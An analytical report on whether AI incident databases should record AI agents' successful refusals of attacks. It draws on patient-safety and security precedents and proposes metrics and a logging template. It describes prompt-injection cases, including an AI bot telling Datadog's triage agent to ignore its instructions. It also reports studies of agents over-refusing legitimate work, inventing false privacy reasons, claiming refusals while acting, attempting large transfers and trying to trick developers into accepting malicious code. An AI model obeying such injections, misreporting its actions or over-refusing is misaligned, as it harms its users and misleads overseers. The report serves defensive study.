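Adding a category for successes to a large incident database may not be enough to get people to report them. In England, the National Health Service's national database, Learn from Patient Safety Events, accepts examples of good care alongside incidents. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) counts 829,300 events recorded from January to March 2026, of which 11,381, or 1.37%, were examples of good care. Incidents that caused no physical harm outnumbered these by about 40 to 1, so staff rarely reported good care even though they were willing to report events in which nobody was physically hurt.

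NHS England counts the good-care entries but leaves them out of the rest of its analysis, although it plans to cover other types of event later. Individual hospitals may be learning from their own entries, but the national figures don't show this. An AI incident database that added an optional box for refusals could easily end up with the same problem of few entries and no plan for reading them.

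In *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (2022), Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues are sympathetic to Safety-II but explain why hospitals struggle to use it. Much of the research only describes everyday work in detail. In Hollnagel's technique for mapping variation, analysts are supposed to "dampen" variation that is getting out of control, but the technique doesn't include a way to do this without going back to the rules and restrictions that Safety-II's proponents criticize. Hospitals that can't keep up with investigating their accidents also have no obvious way to choose which of an almost unlimited number of ordinary cases to study. And there is no agreed measure of success, since counting accidents is the Safety-I approach.

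To choose what to study, they suggest starting with topics that accident investigations have already identified, then looking at how that work normally goes. They give the example of a secretary who used a personal checklist to check patients' blood-thinning treatment before surgery, although this wasn't formally her job. When a plan looked unusual, she could phone the doctors to ask whether they meant it. A manager who didn't know about the checklist could have reorganized her job and accidentally removed a safeguard. The bookkeeper's firm could likewise start with a fraud that has worked on somebody's agent, then look at how its own agent handled the most similar emails.

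The measurement problem is easier to solve for agents than for hospitals. Engineers can count how many new attacks an agent falls for and how many honest requests it wrongly refuses, before and after they make changes based on the record.

### Soldiers, rockets and surgeons

Two studies compared reviewing failures alone with reviewing both failures and successes. In the Norwegian study, both units already used the same method to report and discuss risks and harm to patients, and only one added reports of successes. The study found no significant effect, but it surveyed staff about their workplace and didn't measure how well they did their work. *After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) measured soldiers' performance on a series of navigation exercises. After each day's training, one group discussed only its failures, while the other discussed both its failures and its successes. The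 second group's navigation improved more. Before the experiment, soldiers in both groups had a richer understanding of what had gone wrong than of what had gone right. During the experiment, understanding grew faster in the group that discussed both.

This is the most relevant positive result from any of these fields, but it comes from a single study that compared groups without randomly assigning each soldier. Soldiers also get clear feedback on navigation, because they either reach the right place or don't, and nobody is trying to deceive them. An agent that refuses an emailed request may never find out whether the sender was a fraud.

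Madsen and Desai (2010) reached a different conclusion in *Failing to Learn?*, which follows organizations that launch rockets into orbit. These organizations improved more from their failures than from their successes, and what they learned from failure faded more slowly. But a failed launch usually leads to a long investigation, while engineers have little reason to look for the causes of a successful one. The study therefore mostly compares failures that people examined closely with successes that they didn't. It is good evidence that organizations learn little from successes they don't investigate, but it doesn't show what engineers would learn from investigating a successful launch just as thoroughly.

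The pattern was more complicated among heart surgeons. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) used ten years of data on 71 surgeons who were adopting a new technology, covering more than 6,500 operations. Surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes. The researchers explain this by saying that people tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or circumstances, and so don't look for what they could have done differently.

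An AI company that examines its own agent's failures is similarly tempted to blame an unusual customer or a strange setup. This is a reason to give outsiders access to failures, but only a weak reason to collect successes. Like the rocket data, the surgical data show how results changed with experience, but nobody assigned surgeons to study one kind of case or the other.

### Logs of blocked attacks

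Unlike the studies described so far, work in computer security involves an opponent. Network administrators have been pooling records of failed attacks since 2000, when Johannes Ullrich started DShield. Volunteers around the world send it logs from their firewalls, which block unwanted connections to a network. An entry typically includes the time of the attempt, the address it came from, and a "port" number that indicates which service the sender was trying to reach. An administrator can learn almost nothing from one blocked connection, but if volunteers in many countries suddenly report attempts on the same port, someone may have released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

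In March 2001, according to the Internet Storm Center, which works with DShield's data, sensors recorded a sharp rise in blocked attempts to connect to port 53, which computers use to look up internet addresses. Analysts asked administrators to check their systems, and one in the Netherlands found a worm on some of his machines and sent the analysts a copy. They worked out what it did and published a warning within a day. The blocked attempts alerted the analysts early, but they needed a successful attack to explain the rise. This is only one case, and nobody can say how much later people would have noticed the worm without the logs.

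Zhang, Porras and Ullrich (2008) ran a more rigorous test in *Highly Predictive Blacklisting*. They used DShield's logs to predict which addresses would attack each contributor next, giving more weight to addresses that had attacked other contributors with a similar history of attacks. The resulting blacklists generally included more of the attackers found in later logs than a list of the worst offenders overall or one based only on the contributor's own logs. Records of failed attacks therefore contain information about future attacks, and pooling them adds to it. The test doesn't show how many break-ins the blacklists prevented.

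Software companies also record a few successes when they write about their failures. Sillito and Pope (2024), in *Learning From Lessons Learned*, have so far analyzed 13 public incident reports from companies such as GitHub and Cloudflare, containing 50 stated lessons. Some of the lessons came from actions that had worked, or from problems that could have occurred but didn't. A company investigating an agent that leaked a file could, with little extra work, also note which other requests from that attacker the agent had refused. Recording a lesson doesn't guarantee follow-up, however, and 21 of the 50 lessons had no planned action attached.

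### The missing experiment

Computer security is the closest match for agents under attack, because it is the only one of these fields where an opponent chooses what happens next. But a firewall mostly follows explicit rules, so an administrator can look up why it blocked a connection. An agent's refusal is harder to explain, as a pilot's or nurse's decision is. Attacks on agents are also harder to match with one another. Two firewalls can log the same address and port, but a fraudster can reword the payroll email for each attempt.

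DShield is therefore a good precedent for pooling refusals to spot new campaigns and repeat senders, but it provides no evidence that studying refusals makes an agent better at refusing. The nearest evidence for that is Ellis and Davidi's study of soldiers, and a developer could run a similar experiment on agents.

Several teams of engineers would each get an identical copy of an agent and the same number of hours to improve it. Half would see only cases in which the agent had given in to an attack. The other half would see those cases and the most similar attacks that the agent had refused. Testers who had seen none of these cases would then send every copy new attacks and honest requests that looked suspicious. If the teams that saw the refusals produced agents that fell for fewer attacks without turning away more real auditors, the developer would have a good reason to keep recording refusals.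 If they did no better, the hours would be better spent on the failures.

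## Deciding what counts as a successful defense

A developer who wants to compare the attacks that worked with those an agent refused must first decide which failed attacks count as refusals. An attack can fail because a safeguard outside the agent stopped it, or because the agent never saw it, tried to comply but couldn't, turns down most unusual requests, or recognized the manipulation. A failed attack counts as a successful defense only if the agent read the message and declined, and developers learn less from a refusal made out of general caution than from one based on recognizing the attack.

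### Five ways for an attack to fail

Agents can complete a security test without seeing the attack planted in it. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) planted malicious posts on working copies of Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab. In one task, the agent had to comment on a GitLab issue to say that someone was working on it. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contained the attack. They rewrote the task so that the correct comment depended on the description.

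Xiao (2026) dealt with the same problem in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, using a check that would also work on a live log. Xiao put a unique marker in each planted text and searched for it in what the agent's tools returned. In 12 of 63 pairs of tasks, the tools never returned the planted text. If the payroll email appears nowhere in what the software gave the model, the agent never saw it. Some developers hide attacks from agents on purpose. Nikolić and colleagues mask the parts of a web page that strangers can write. Strengthened versions of the WASP attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent and never against one with masking. The record should credit the mask for that result.

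An agent may also follow the attacker's instructions but fail to complete the task. In *WASP*, Evtimov and colleagues found that agents began following the planted instructions in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%. They call this "security by incompetence". *AgentDojo* (2024), an earlier set of tests, also found that models that are bad at ordinary tasks often fail at the attacker's task too. In the log, such a case starts with the steps the attacker asked for and ends in an error or a wrong click. It counts as a failed defense, because a more capable model would probably have finished the task. The *WASP* figures are for models from early 2025, and Nikolić and colleagues report that the original attacks no longer work on recent models.

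If an outside safeguard stopped the attack, its timing matters. The agent gave in if a filter blocked the outgoing message after the agent had attached the files, but it was never tested if a spam filter stopped the attack before the agent read anything. The log therefore needs to record when each safeguard acted and when the agent took each action.

General caution and recognition are the hardest to tell apart, because both can produce the same refusal. The best test is to send the agent a legitimate request that closely resembles the attack. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) calls these requests "safe twins". In its simulated workplaces, Claude Opus 4.6 took a prohibited action in 4% of adversarial conversations, compared with 7% for Llama-3.3-70B. But Opus completed only 74% of the safe twins, compared with 98% for Llama, so some of its lower rate of prohibited actions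 may have come from refusing more requests of every kind. *CARI* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents, with 15 malicious and 15 legitimate trials for each attack. A firm that can't rerun a case can at least look up how its agent handled the most similar legitimate request.

The agent's stated reason for refusing is another clue, but agents don't always give one. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals by whether the model cited harm, a lack of ability, both or neither. In response to harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B refused without citing either reason about two thirds of the time, while Qwen3-8B did so about 1% of the time.

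Agents also make reasons up. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave agents tools that silently returned empty or broken results. Some agents told the user that privacy rules prevented an answer, although no such rules existed. This happened in 1 of 396 valid runs with neutral instructions, and in 15 of 380 after Singh added instructions to prioritize privacy and data security. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records. Someone reading the log can catch this by comparing the stated reason with what the tool returned. Judging whether a genuine reason was also sound takes closer analysis of the case.

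Some cases will stay unclear. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) examines attacks that failed to plant a false memory in an agent and sorts the agent's replies into refused, ignored, accepted but not stored, and ambiguous. "Ignored" means that the agent did its owner's task and took no notice of the attack, which leaves little evidence of why. A record of defenses also needs a category for unclear cases, because without one, analysts will tend to credit the agent with recognizing attacks it may not have noticed.

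### Partial defenses and near misses

An agent can refuse a request and then grant a variant of it. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent refused a researcher's direct request for a Social Security number, but when asked, it forwarded the whole email thread containing the number. In another case, a researcher who had already extracted private emails from an agent tried several times to persuade it to change a bank account number in the stored messages, and the agent refused. A single label of "success" or "failure" would be misleading for either exchange, so the record should give a separate result for each thing the attacker wanted.

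An entry should stay open after the agent's first refusal, because the agent may still fail later in the conversation. Asif and colleagues plotted 16 conversations that ended in an unsafe action. None of the agents had failed in the first four turns, half had failed by turn 11, and the last failed at turn 19. Their simulated attackers adjusted each message to the agent's previous reply, and every model took unsafe actions at a higher rate than it did with attackers that didn't see the replies.

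An agent's own account isn't enough to establish that it refused. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and hold back on the other, which differs in a single detail. Most of the reasons to hold back were ordinary problems, such as conflicting records or a broken tool, rather than attacks. In 17.8% of the runs in which the agent should have held back, it did not act but never told the user that anything was wrong. In 2.6%, it took the action and also said that it had declined. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes the same mismatch, in which a model refuses in its text while it makes the forbidden tool call. A reviewer whose log keeps only the agent's messages would count these mismatches as defenses.

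Near misses are worth recording, but as failures of the agent. In tests by Liu and colleagues, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 when they should have held back. The payments failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

### What a log of defenses leaves out

Even when every message in a log is labeled correctly, someone who looks only at successful defenses can choose the wrong agent. Suppose two agents each handle the same 1,000 messages, of which 20 are manipulative and 980 are legitimate. Agent A refuses 19 manipulative messages and 196 legitimate ones. Agent B refuses 17 manipulative messages and 10 legitimate ones. Refusals of legitimate messages are false alarms, and legitimate messages that the agents act on are correct acceptances. Agent A has more successful defenses, but only 19 of its 215 refusals (9%) are justified, compared with 17 of B's 27 (63%).

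A count of refusals mixes together how well an agent tells manipulative messages from legitimate ones and how readily it refuses. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. It models the agent as giving each message a suspicion score and refusing everything above a threshold. Manipulative messages tend to score higher than legitimate ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is zero when it lies midway between the averages and negative when the agent refuses more readily. The calculation can be useful even if the agent doesn't actually compute a suspicion score.

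Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of manipulative messages the agent refused, and F is the share of legitimate messages it refused. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. For agent A, H is 95% and F is 20%, so d′ is 1.645 − (−0.842), or 2.49. For agent B, H is 85% and F is about 1%, so d′ is 1.036 − (−2.319), or 3.36.

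| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative messages refused (of 20) | 19 | 17 |
| Legitimate messages refused (of 980) | 196 | 10 |
| Legitimate messages accepted (of 980) | 784 | 970 |
| Share of refusals that were justified | 9% | 63% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.49 | 3.36 |
| Threshold, c | −0.40 | 0.64 |

B is better at telling attacks from legitimate messages. A stops more attacks only because its threshold is lower. Under this model, if B's developer lowered its threshold until it also caught 19 of the 20 attacks, B would refuse about 43 legitimate messages, compared with A's 196. If A's developer raised its threshold until it refused only 10 legitimate messages, A would catch about 11 of the 20 attacks.

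A firm might still prefer A if it couldn't change either agent. A stops two more attacks but raises 186 more false alarms, or 93 for each extra attack stopped. That could be worthwhile if a successful attack exposed eighty people's bank details and a false alarm took only a minute of the bookkeeper's time, but not if the agent's refusals held up invoices for days.

The example has only 20 attacks, so a difference of two could easily be chance. The formulas also fail if an agent refuses every attack, because z(100%) is infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth avoid this by adding 0.5 to each refusal count and 1 to each total. With that correction, B's d′ (3.27) is still well above A's (2.31).

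The share of refusals that are justified depends heavily on what proportion of messages are attacks. If half were attacks, as in many laboratory tests, and A refused the same proportions of attacks and legitimate messages as before, 83% of its refusals would be justified instead of 9%, with no change in its sensitivity or threshold. A vendor could therefore quote the 83% honestly and still mislead a firm that gets 20 attacks in 1,000 messages.

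A firm can get these numbers by reviewing every refusal and a random sample of the acceptances, rather than all 1,000 messages. The sample will give a good estimate of how many requests the agent correctly accepted, but it is a poor way to find the attacks that got through. B accepted 973 messages, including three attacks. If the firm checked 100 of those messages at random, it would have a 72% chance of missing all three attacks. To measure how often an agent misses attacks, the firm needs to stage some, which it can label in advance.

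### Sensitivity and threshold in real models

Liu and colleagues calculated sensitivity and threshold for 17 models, treating the tasks on which the agent should hold back as the signal. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same sensitivity (1.78 and 1.73) but very different thresholds (0.47 and 0.01). Opus held back on roughly 80% of the tasks where it should have and on 19% of those it should have done, compared with about 66% and 9% for GPT-5.5. Judged only by correct refusals, Opus would look much more discerning than GPT-5.5, but the difference was mainly that it refused more readily.

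Developers can change the threshold fairly easily by rewording the agent's standing instructions (the system prompt). Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. The average threshold was 0.55 under prompts that encouraged direct answers and 0.30 under prompts that encouraged refusal, and every model shifted in the same direction. More explicit instructions also lowered the threshold, while sensitivity stayed almost the same. They tested chat requests rather than agents' tasks, and used only about 30 requests for each of the three most advanced models, so the result may not carry over fully. Still, if a developer adds a stern warning to an agent's instructions and then logs more successful defenses, the agent may simply be refusing more requests of every kind.

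### How often agents refuse honest requests

Over-refusal is the unnecessary refusal of legitimate requests. Measured rates vary widely, partly because some tests use requests that resemble attacks and others use routine work. In tests by Asif and colleagues, the share of permitted tasks refused or needlessly restricted was 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 33% for Mistral Large 3. Mistral also took the prohibited action in 58% of adversarial conversations, so its frequent refusals did not mean it was safe.

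Routine programming work produces far fewer false alarms. *SkillShield* (2026) tested security instructions for coding agents on 731 ordinary software tasks. Models refused only 0.11% to 0.14% of the tasks on average when given rules that anticipated attacks. With one version of the rules distilled from past failures, the average was 1.49%, which is still low. The difference matters to anyone who studies only failures, because the anticipatory rules mostly named specific commands that ordinary tasks don't contain, while the rules drawn from failures relied on broader warning signs that sometimes appear in ordinary tasks too.

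An agent that learns only from refusals may also start refusing ordinary tasks. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing none of its ordinary tasks to refusing 14.8% after it was shown 20 examples of earlier refusals. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed below 1% in the same test. A developer who adds an agent's successful defenses to its instructions should probably also include examples of requests it correctly accepted, and should measure over-refusal before and after the change.

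Safeguards outside the agent also raise false alarms, which should be counted separately. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluated detectors that scan text for prompt injections. Their false-alarm rates on harmless text returned by agents' tools ranged from 0% to over 90%. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks there. Testing this detector only on emails would not have revealed the problem.

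Sometimes an attacker wants the agent to refuse. Xiao planted fake compliance warnings in documents to stop agents from doing legitimate work. With their normal instructions, three models gave in in 9.8% to 27.5% of cases. When Xiao added an instruction to put caution first, the range rose to between 41.2% and 86.3%. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest increase, from 9.8% to 86.3%. Without the fake warnings, it completed 96% of the same tasks under both sets of instructions. A log that counts every refusal as a successful defense would therefore misclassify these successful attacks. In a smaller set of 15 tasks, Xiao labeled how trustworthy each source was and told the agents to check warnings against official records. Gemini then completed all 15 despite the fake warnings, compared with 13% of them under the cautious instructions.

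### A record template

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping three kinds of information for investigating incidents: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of its tools. Records of successful defenses need all of these, plus fields that show why the attack failed and how the agent treats honest requests. The field for outside safeguards overlaps with the Agent Incident Registry's coding of safeguards. The fictional entry below covers the payroll email, handled by an agent with agent B's record on legitimate messages.

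| Field | Why it is there | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, version and permissions | The same email may get a different response after an update. | Inbox agent; model and instructions as of March 2; can read the payroll folder and send email |
| Time and source | Several attempts from one source may be an attack in development. | Monday, 8:52 a.m.; outside address not in the firm's contacts; real attack, not staged |
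| Owner's request | It shows what the agent was supposed to be doing. | "Deal with anything routine in this morning's mail" |
| Message as the agent received it | It proves that the agent saw the attack. | Full text in a restricted file; the text appears in the log of what the mail tool returned |
| What the attacker wanted | A refusal may itself be the attacker's goal. | Last quarter's payroll files |
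| Evidence that it was an attack | Without it, a false alarm can pass for a defense. | The bookkeeper phoned the auditors, who had not sent the email |
| Actions and their effects | An agent's actions can contradict its words. | Looked up the auditors in the contact list; did not open the payroll folder; sent nothing |
| What the agent told its owner | A silent refusal leaves the owner unwarned. | Listed the email as "not handled"; raised no alert |
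| Stated reason | It is a clue to the cause, but the agent may have invented it. | "The sender's address does not match the one on file." The contact list confirms this. |
| Outside safeguards | They may deserve the credit. | The spam filter let the email through; no other safeguard acted |
| Later attempts | An agent may refuse at first and give in later. | Two more emails by Wednesday, both refused; checked until Friday |
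| Matching legitimate request | It helps to separate recognition from general caution. | Same request from the auditors' real address, in a test copy: the agent prepared the files for approval in 9 of 10 runs |
| Why the attack failed | Analysts can group similar cases. | Probably recognized |
| Counts for the period | They put the defense in proportion. | 1,000 messages; 27 refused, of which 10 were legitimate; 100 of the other 973 checked, all legitimate |

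Software can fill in about half of these fields from the log. A person has to supply the matching request, the cause, and the evidence that the message was an attack, so a firm may want to complete those fields only for cases that look new or unusual. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests making details that are hard to assess at first optional in incident reports, or collecting them in a follow-up. The same approach would work here, with the cause marked "undetermined" until somebody has run the matching request.

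## What existing AI incident databases keep and leave out

A bookkeeper who wrote up the refused payroll email in full would struggle to find a public database that would accept it. There are six obvious candidates. The AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) collect harms from all kinds of AI, mostly from news reports. MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk. The other two, a list kept by METR, which evaluates AI models, and the Agent Incident Registry of Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, cover only agents.

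The three general databases overlap, so adding their sizes would count some incidents more than once. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged them as of early September 2026, removing duplicates and any OECD records that described no actual harm. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016. The separate counts for the two smaller databases are older. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) counted 905 in AIAAIC in May 2024.

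| Collection | What it admits | Who selects and codes | Size | Could a successful defense enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Anyone can submit; editors review | 962 in March 2025; incident numbers have since reached at least 1,680 | Rarely |
| OECD monitor | Events that led to harm ("incidents") or plausibly could ("hazards") | Software gathers and labels news articles | 6,129 incidents after screening, September 2026 | Arguably as a hazard, if the press covers it |
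| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI or automation | Anyone can submit; reviewers check | 905 in May 2024; 2,872 together with the AI Incident Database in September 2026 | Only if it causes a public stir |
| MIT's tracker | Entries in the AI Incident Database | MIT's risk categories | Depends on the AI Incident Database | Only if that database admits it |
| METR's list | Agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions | METR selects; an AI model grades severity | 44 | No |
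| Agent Incident Registry | Disclosed events with agents as actors, targets or sources | A rule engine, then a human curator | 487, in Kumar and colleagues' count | Yes, if someone has published it |

AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, so a correct refusal doesn't qualify. In practice, the repository also includes entries that don't fit this definition. Agarwal and Nene cite, for example, one about Adobe training its image model on competitors' pictures. The repository might therefore include an agent's mistaken refusal to pay a hospital's supplier as a controversy, but it probably wouldn't include a correct refusal to pay a fraudster.

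METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers agents that overreached or deceived the people they worked for, so it leaves out successful defenses, which involve an agent and an outsider. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations but included only the 18 cases that looked most interesting in a quick review. It also notes that there were probably other attempts to cheat that failed.

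Only the last collection, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, has a clear place for the payroll email. It sorts events into attacks seen in the wild, safety failures without an attacker, disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations. It separately notes whether anyone suffered real consequences, so it can include an attempted attack that harmed nobody. Curators also record whether a guardrail was present and what it did, though it's unclear from the published summary of the method whether a model's own refusal counts as one. The main obstacle is that Enkrypt AI requires a source its curators can retrieve and quote, and the bookkeeper's log is private.

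### What the records contain

The databases' definitions only partly predict which events they include. In December 2025, Garmin's Autoland system landed a small passenger plane that had lost cabin pressure over Colorado. It was the system's first use in a real emergency, and nobody was hurt. The OECD monitor's record, *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), has the severity label "AI incident". According to the record's AI-generated explanation, the definition covers AI use that led to harm "or its prevention". The official definition, as quoted by Ezell and colleagues, covers only harm, so the labeling software appears to have added prevention.

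The software also labeled each news article separately. Of the 38 articles about the landing, it labeled 34 as incidents, one as a hazard and three as "complementary information". Two articles from the same Denver television station got different labels. Another ten articles in the record cover unrelated subjects, such as French license-plate cameras and Chinese rules for companion chatbots.

A success can therefore enter the OECD monitor, but by accident and under the same label as a fatal crash. Anyone who counts "incidents" without reading them will count a safe landing as a harm. The screening by Allmendinger and colleagues should remove such cases, but casual users of the monitor won't repeat it. The record is also unreliable about what Autoland prevented. Several articles report that the pilot was incapacitated, while another reports that the crew deliberately left Autoland in control.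 If the crew were conscious and able to fly, they might have landed safely without it.

"Hazard" is just as broad a category, and a single record can stand for no events, one event or hundreds. The OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) is a hazard record based on a company's forecast about AI agents, with no event behind it. Another, the OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), is based on OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), by contrast, is one record for a study of nearly 700 cases.

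Human editors run the AI Incident Database, and its entries are more orderly. Its *GitHub* page describes six incidents connected to the code-sharing site, and none is about an agent resisting manipulation. This is a tiny sample, but it fits the editors' rule, described earlier, against counting safeguards that worked as designed.

One of the six, Incident 1633, ended without known harm. It covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, in which agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Many of these were reportedly attempts to trick real developers into accepting malicious code. The event qualifies as near harm because the institute, not the agents, detected and contained the activity.

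The OECD monitor appears to list the same episode as *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026). The AI-generated summary attributes the AI to "a British government lab", although the lab was testing other companies' models. It credits a student in Texas with exposing the attack, and the entry's explanation treats the attempt itself as a harm. The same reasoning applied to fraud would make the payroll email an incident whether or not the agent sent the files.

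### A failure and two refusals

Two very similar cases from February 2026 show what a database loses by keeping only failures. In both, a software company used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort the bug reports and requests that strangers post on GitHub. In the first, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown attacker reportedly used prompt injection against the sorting agent of Cline, a coding tool. The attacker also exploited a second weakness to obtain publishing credentials, and an unauthorized version of Cline's software was released.

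The second case, ten days after that release, comes from the target's own blog. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes an attack on Datadog, which sells monitoring software. The attacker was itself an AI agent, called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to run on a Claude model. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that the agent ran its own code on several targets and stole credentials.

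On February 27, hackerbot-claw posted two fake bug reports to Datadog's main repository, about 14 minutes apart. In the first, it told the sorting agent to ignore its instructions and label every open issue. In the second, it told the agent to edit the file that lists who is responsible for the code. In both, it named specific defenses in the sorting agent's instructions and told the agent to disregard them. The sorting agent refused both times. In one reply, it called the report "a malicious issue attempting to manipulate me" and continued its normal work.

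Hamsen and colleagues published the attack text, the agent's words, the times and the permissions involved, which is most of what a good record of a defense needs. They also explain that the second attack would not have granted any access even if the agent had obeyed, because the team it named didn't exist. An analyst could compare this case with Cline's to examine whether the model version, the instructions or the permissions made the difference, but the AI Incident Database has an obvious place only for the Cline case.

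Their conclusion that the agent's output confirmed the workflow "was not vulnerable to prompt injection" is too strong, though. Later in the same post, they cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of getting at least one injection past Claude Opus 4.6. If the attempts were independent, a model with that failure rate would still resist both of any two attempts more than 99% of the time.

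A published account of one success can also be wrong about others. Pillar Security, another security company, reports that in the same campaign Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refused an injection within 82 seconds while reviewing code for a different project. Pillar calls this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it happened. Datadog's two refusals contradict that claim, and a shared registry of defenses might have made the mistake easier to catch.

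### The filters between an event and an entry

Before an event enters a public database, someone usually has to notice it, someone has to disclose it, a journalist or researcher has to write about it, and a person has to submit the story or a crawler has to find it. An editor or software then decides whether it belongs in the database.

A stolen payroll file is more likely to reach an incident database than a request the agent refused. Refusals often go unreported because the agent may not mention them and its owner has no damage to explain. Even when there is real harm, companies seldom report it voluntarily. Among 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%.

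Press coverage narrows the selection further. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news-based databases favor sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harms. An email that nobody answered is even less newsworthy than those harms. The preferences of the few people who submit stories also affect the selection. When Agarwal and Nene looked in 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Delays distort the picture too. The database's editors noted in a late-2025 roundup that some events had surfaced or been processed late.

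Datadog's refusals got past the early filters because the same attacker had run code in another of the company's repositories two hours earlier. Datadog's security team was therefore already investigating and had a successful attack to write about. Pillar Security also had a commercial interest in publishing. If these cases are typical, most refusals that become public will accompany a failure or help to sell a product.

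*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the American regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Estimating coverage this way requires overlapping sources, and when an AI agent refuses a request in private, the only record is usually its owner's log.

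### Liability and advertising

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped that companies would contribute their own records. Eight years later, McGregor (2026) concludes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that they haven't, and blames the law. People who sue over a defective product have to show harm, which is what an incident report describes. Their lawyers may be able to obtain the report through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit can demand the other's documents. Companies therefore have a reason not to record their failures, and those that understand their failures best have the strongest reason.

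McGregor thinks the danger is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending. Many companies instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". He advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements.

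Anonymity might help a little. Two of the 44 incidents on METR's list came from companies that shared them on condition of anonymity. But two is few for an assessment that the companies had agreed to take part in.

A record of successes seems much safer to keep than a record of failures, because when an agent refuses a malicious email, nobody is harmed and so nobody has grounds to sue. But if the same trick later works, a plaintiff could use the earlier refusals to argue that the company knew about the attack and should have done more. The larger problem is that the company has to record failures alongside successes to compare the two or count attempts, and the recorded failures expose it to liability again.

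A cautious lawyer might therefore approve the successes and strike out the rest, leaving a record that serves only as advertising. McGregor tells company lawyers that incident reporting is the best way to support the claim that their products are getting safer. That is true of a complete record, but a company can make the same claim with a selective one. Datadog uses its post to promote its own security products and invites readers to try them, but it also admits that an attacker exploited one of its workflows and explains how. Readers can check a record of defenses for similar admissions, since a record with no failures or false alarms has probably been edited.

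Requiring companies to publish wouldn't automatically fix this. Allmendinger and colleagues review research on cybersecurity warnings in securities filings. These warnings once had some connection with later breaches, but the connection weakened after the regulator issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include warnings regardless of their exposure. Filings about AI already contain similar language. Meta's annual report of January 2026 lists prompt injection among the problems its agents might have, but investors can't learn from it how often prompt injection is tried or how often it works. A mandatory statement about resisted attacks could become just as routine.

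Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. Those records were specific, whereas a company can warn about AI risks in general terms. A disclosure rule for agents would probably need to require numbers too, including counts of failures and wrongly refused requests.

### What the law requires

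According to a mid-2026 summary by Mengesha and colleagues, reporting laws cover only the most serious cases. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, serious incidents involving high-risk systems must be reported to national authorities. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to combine the two sets of reports or publish them. Refusals and many near misses would fall outside both articles.

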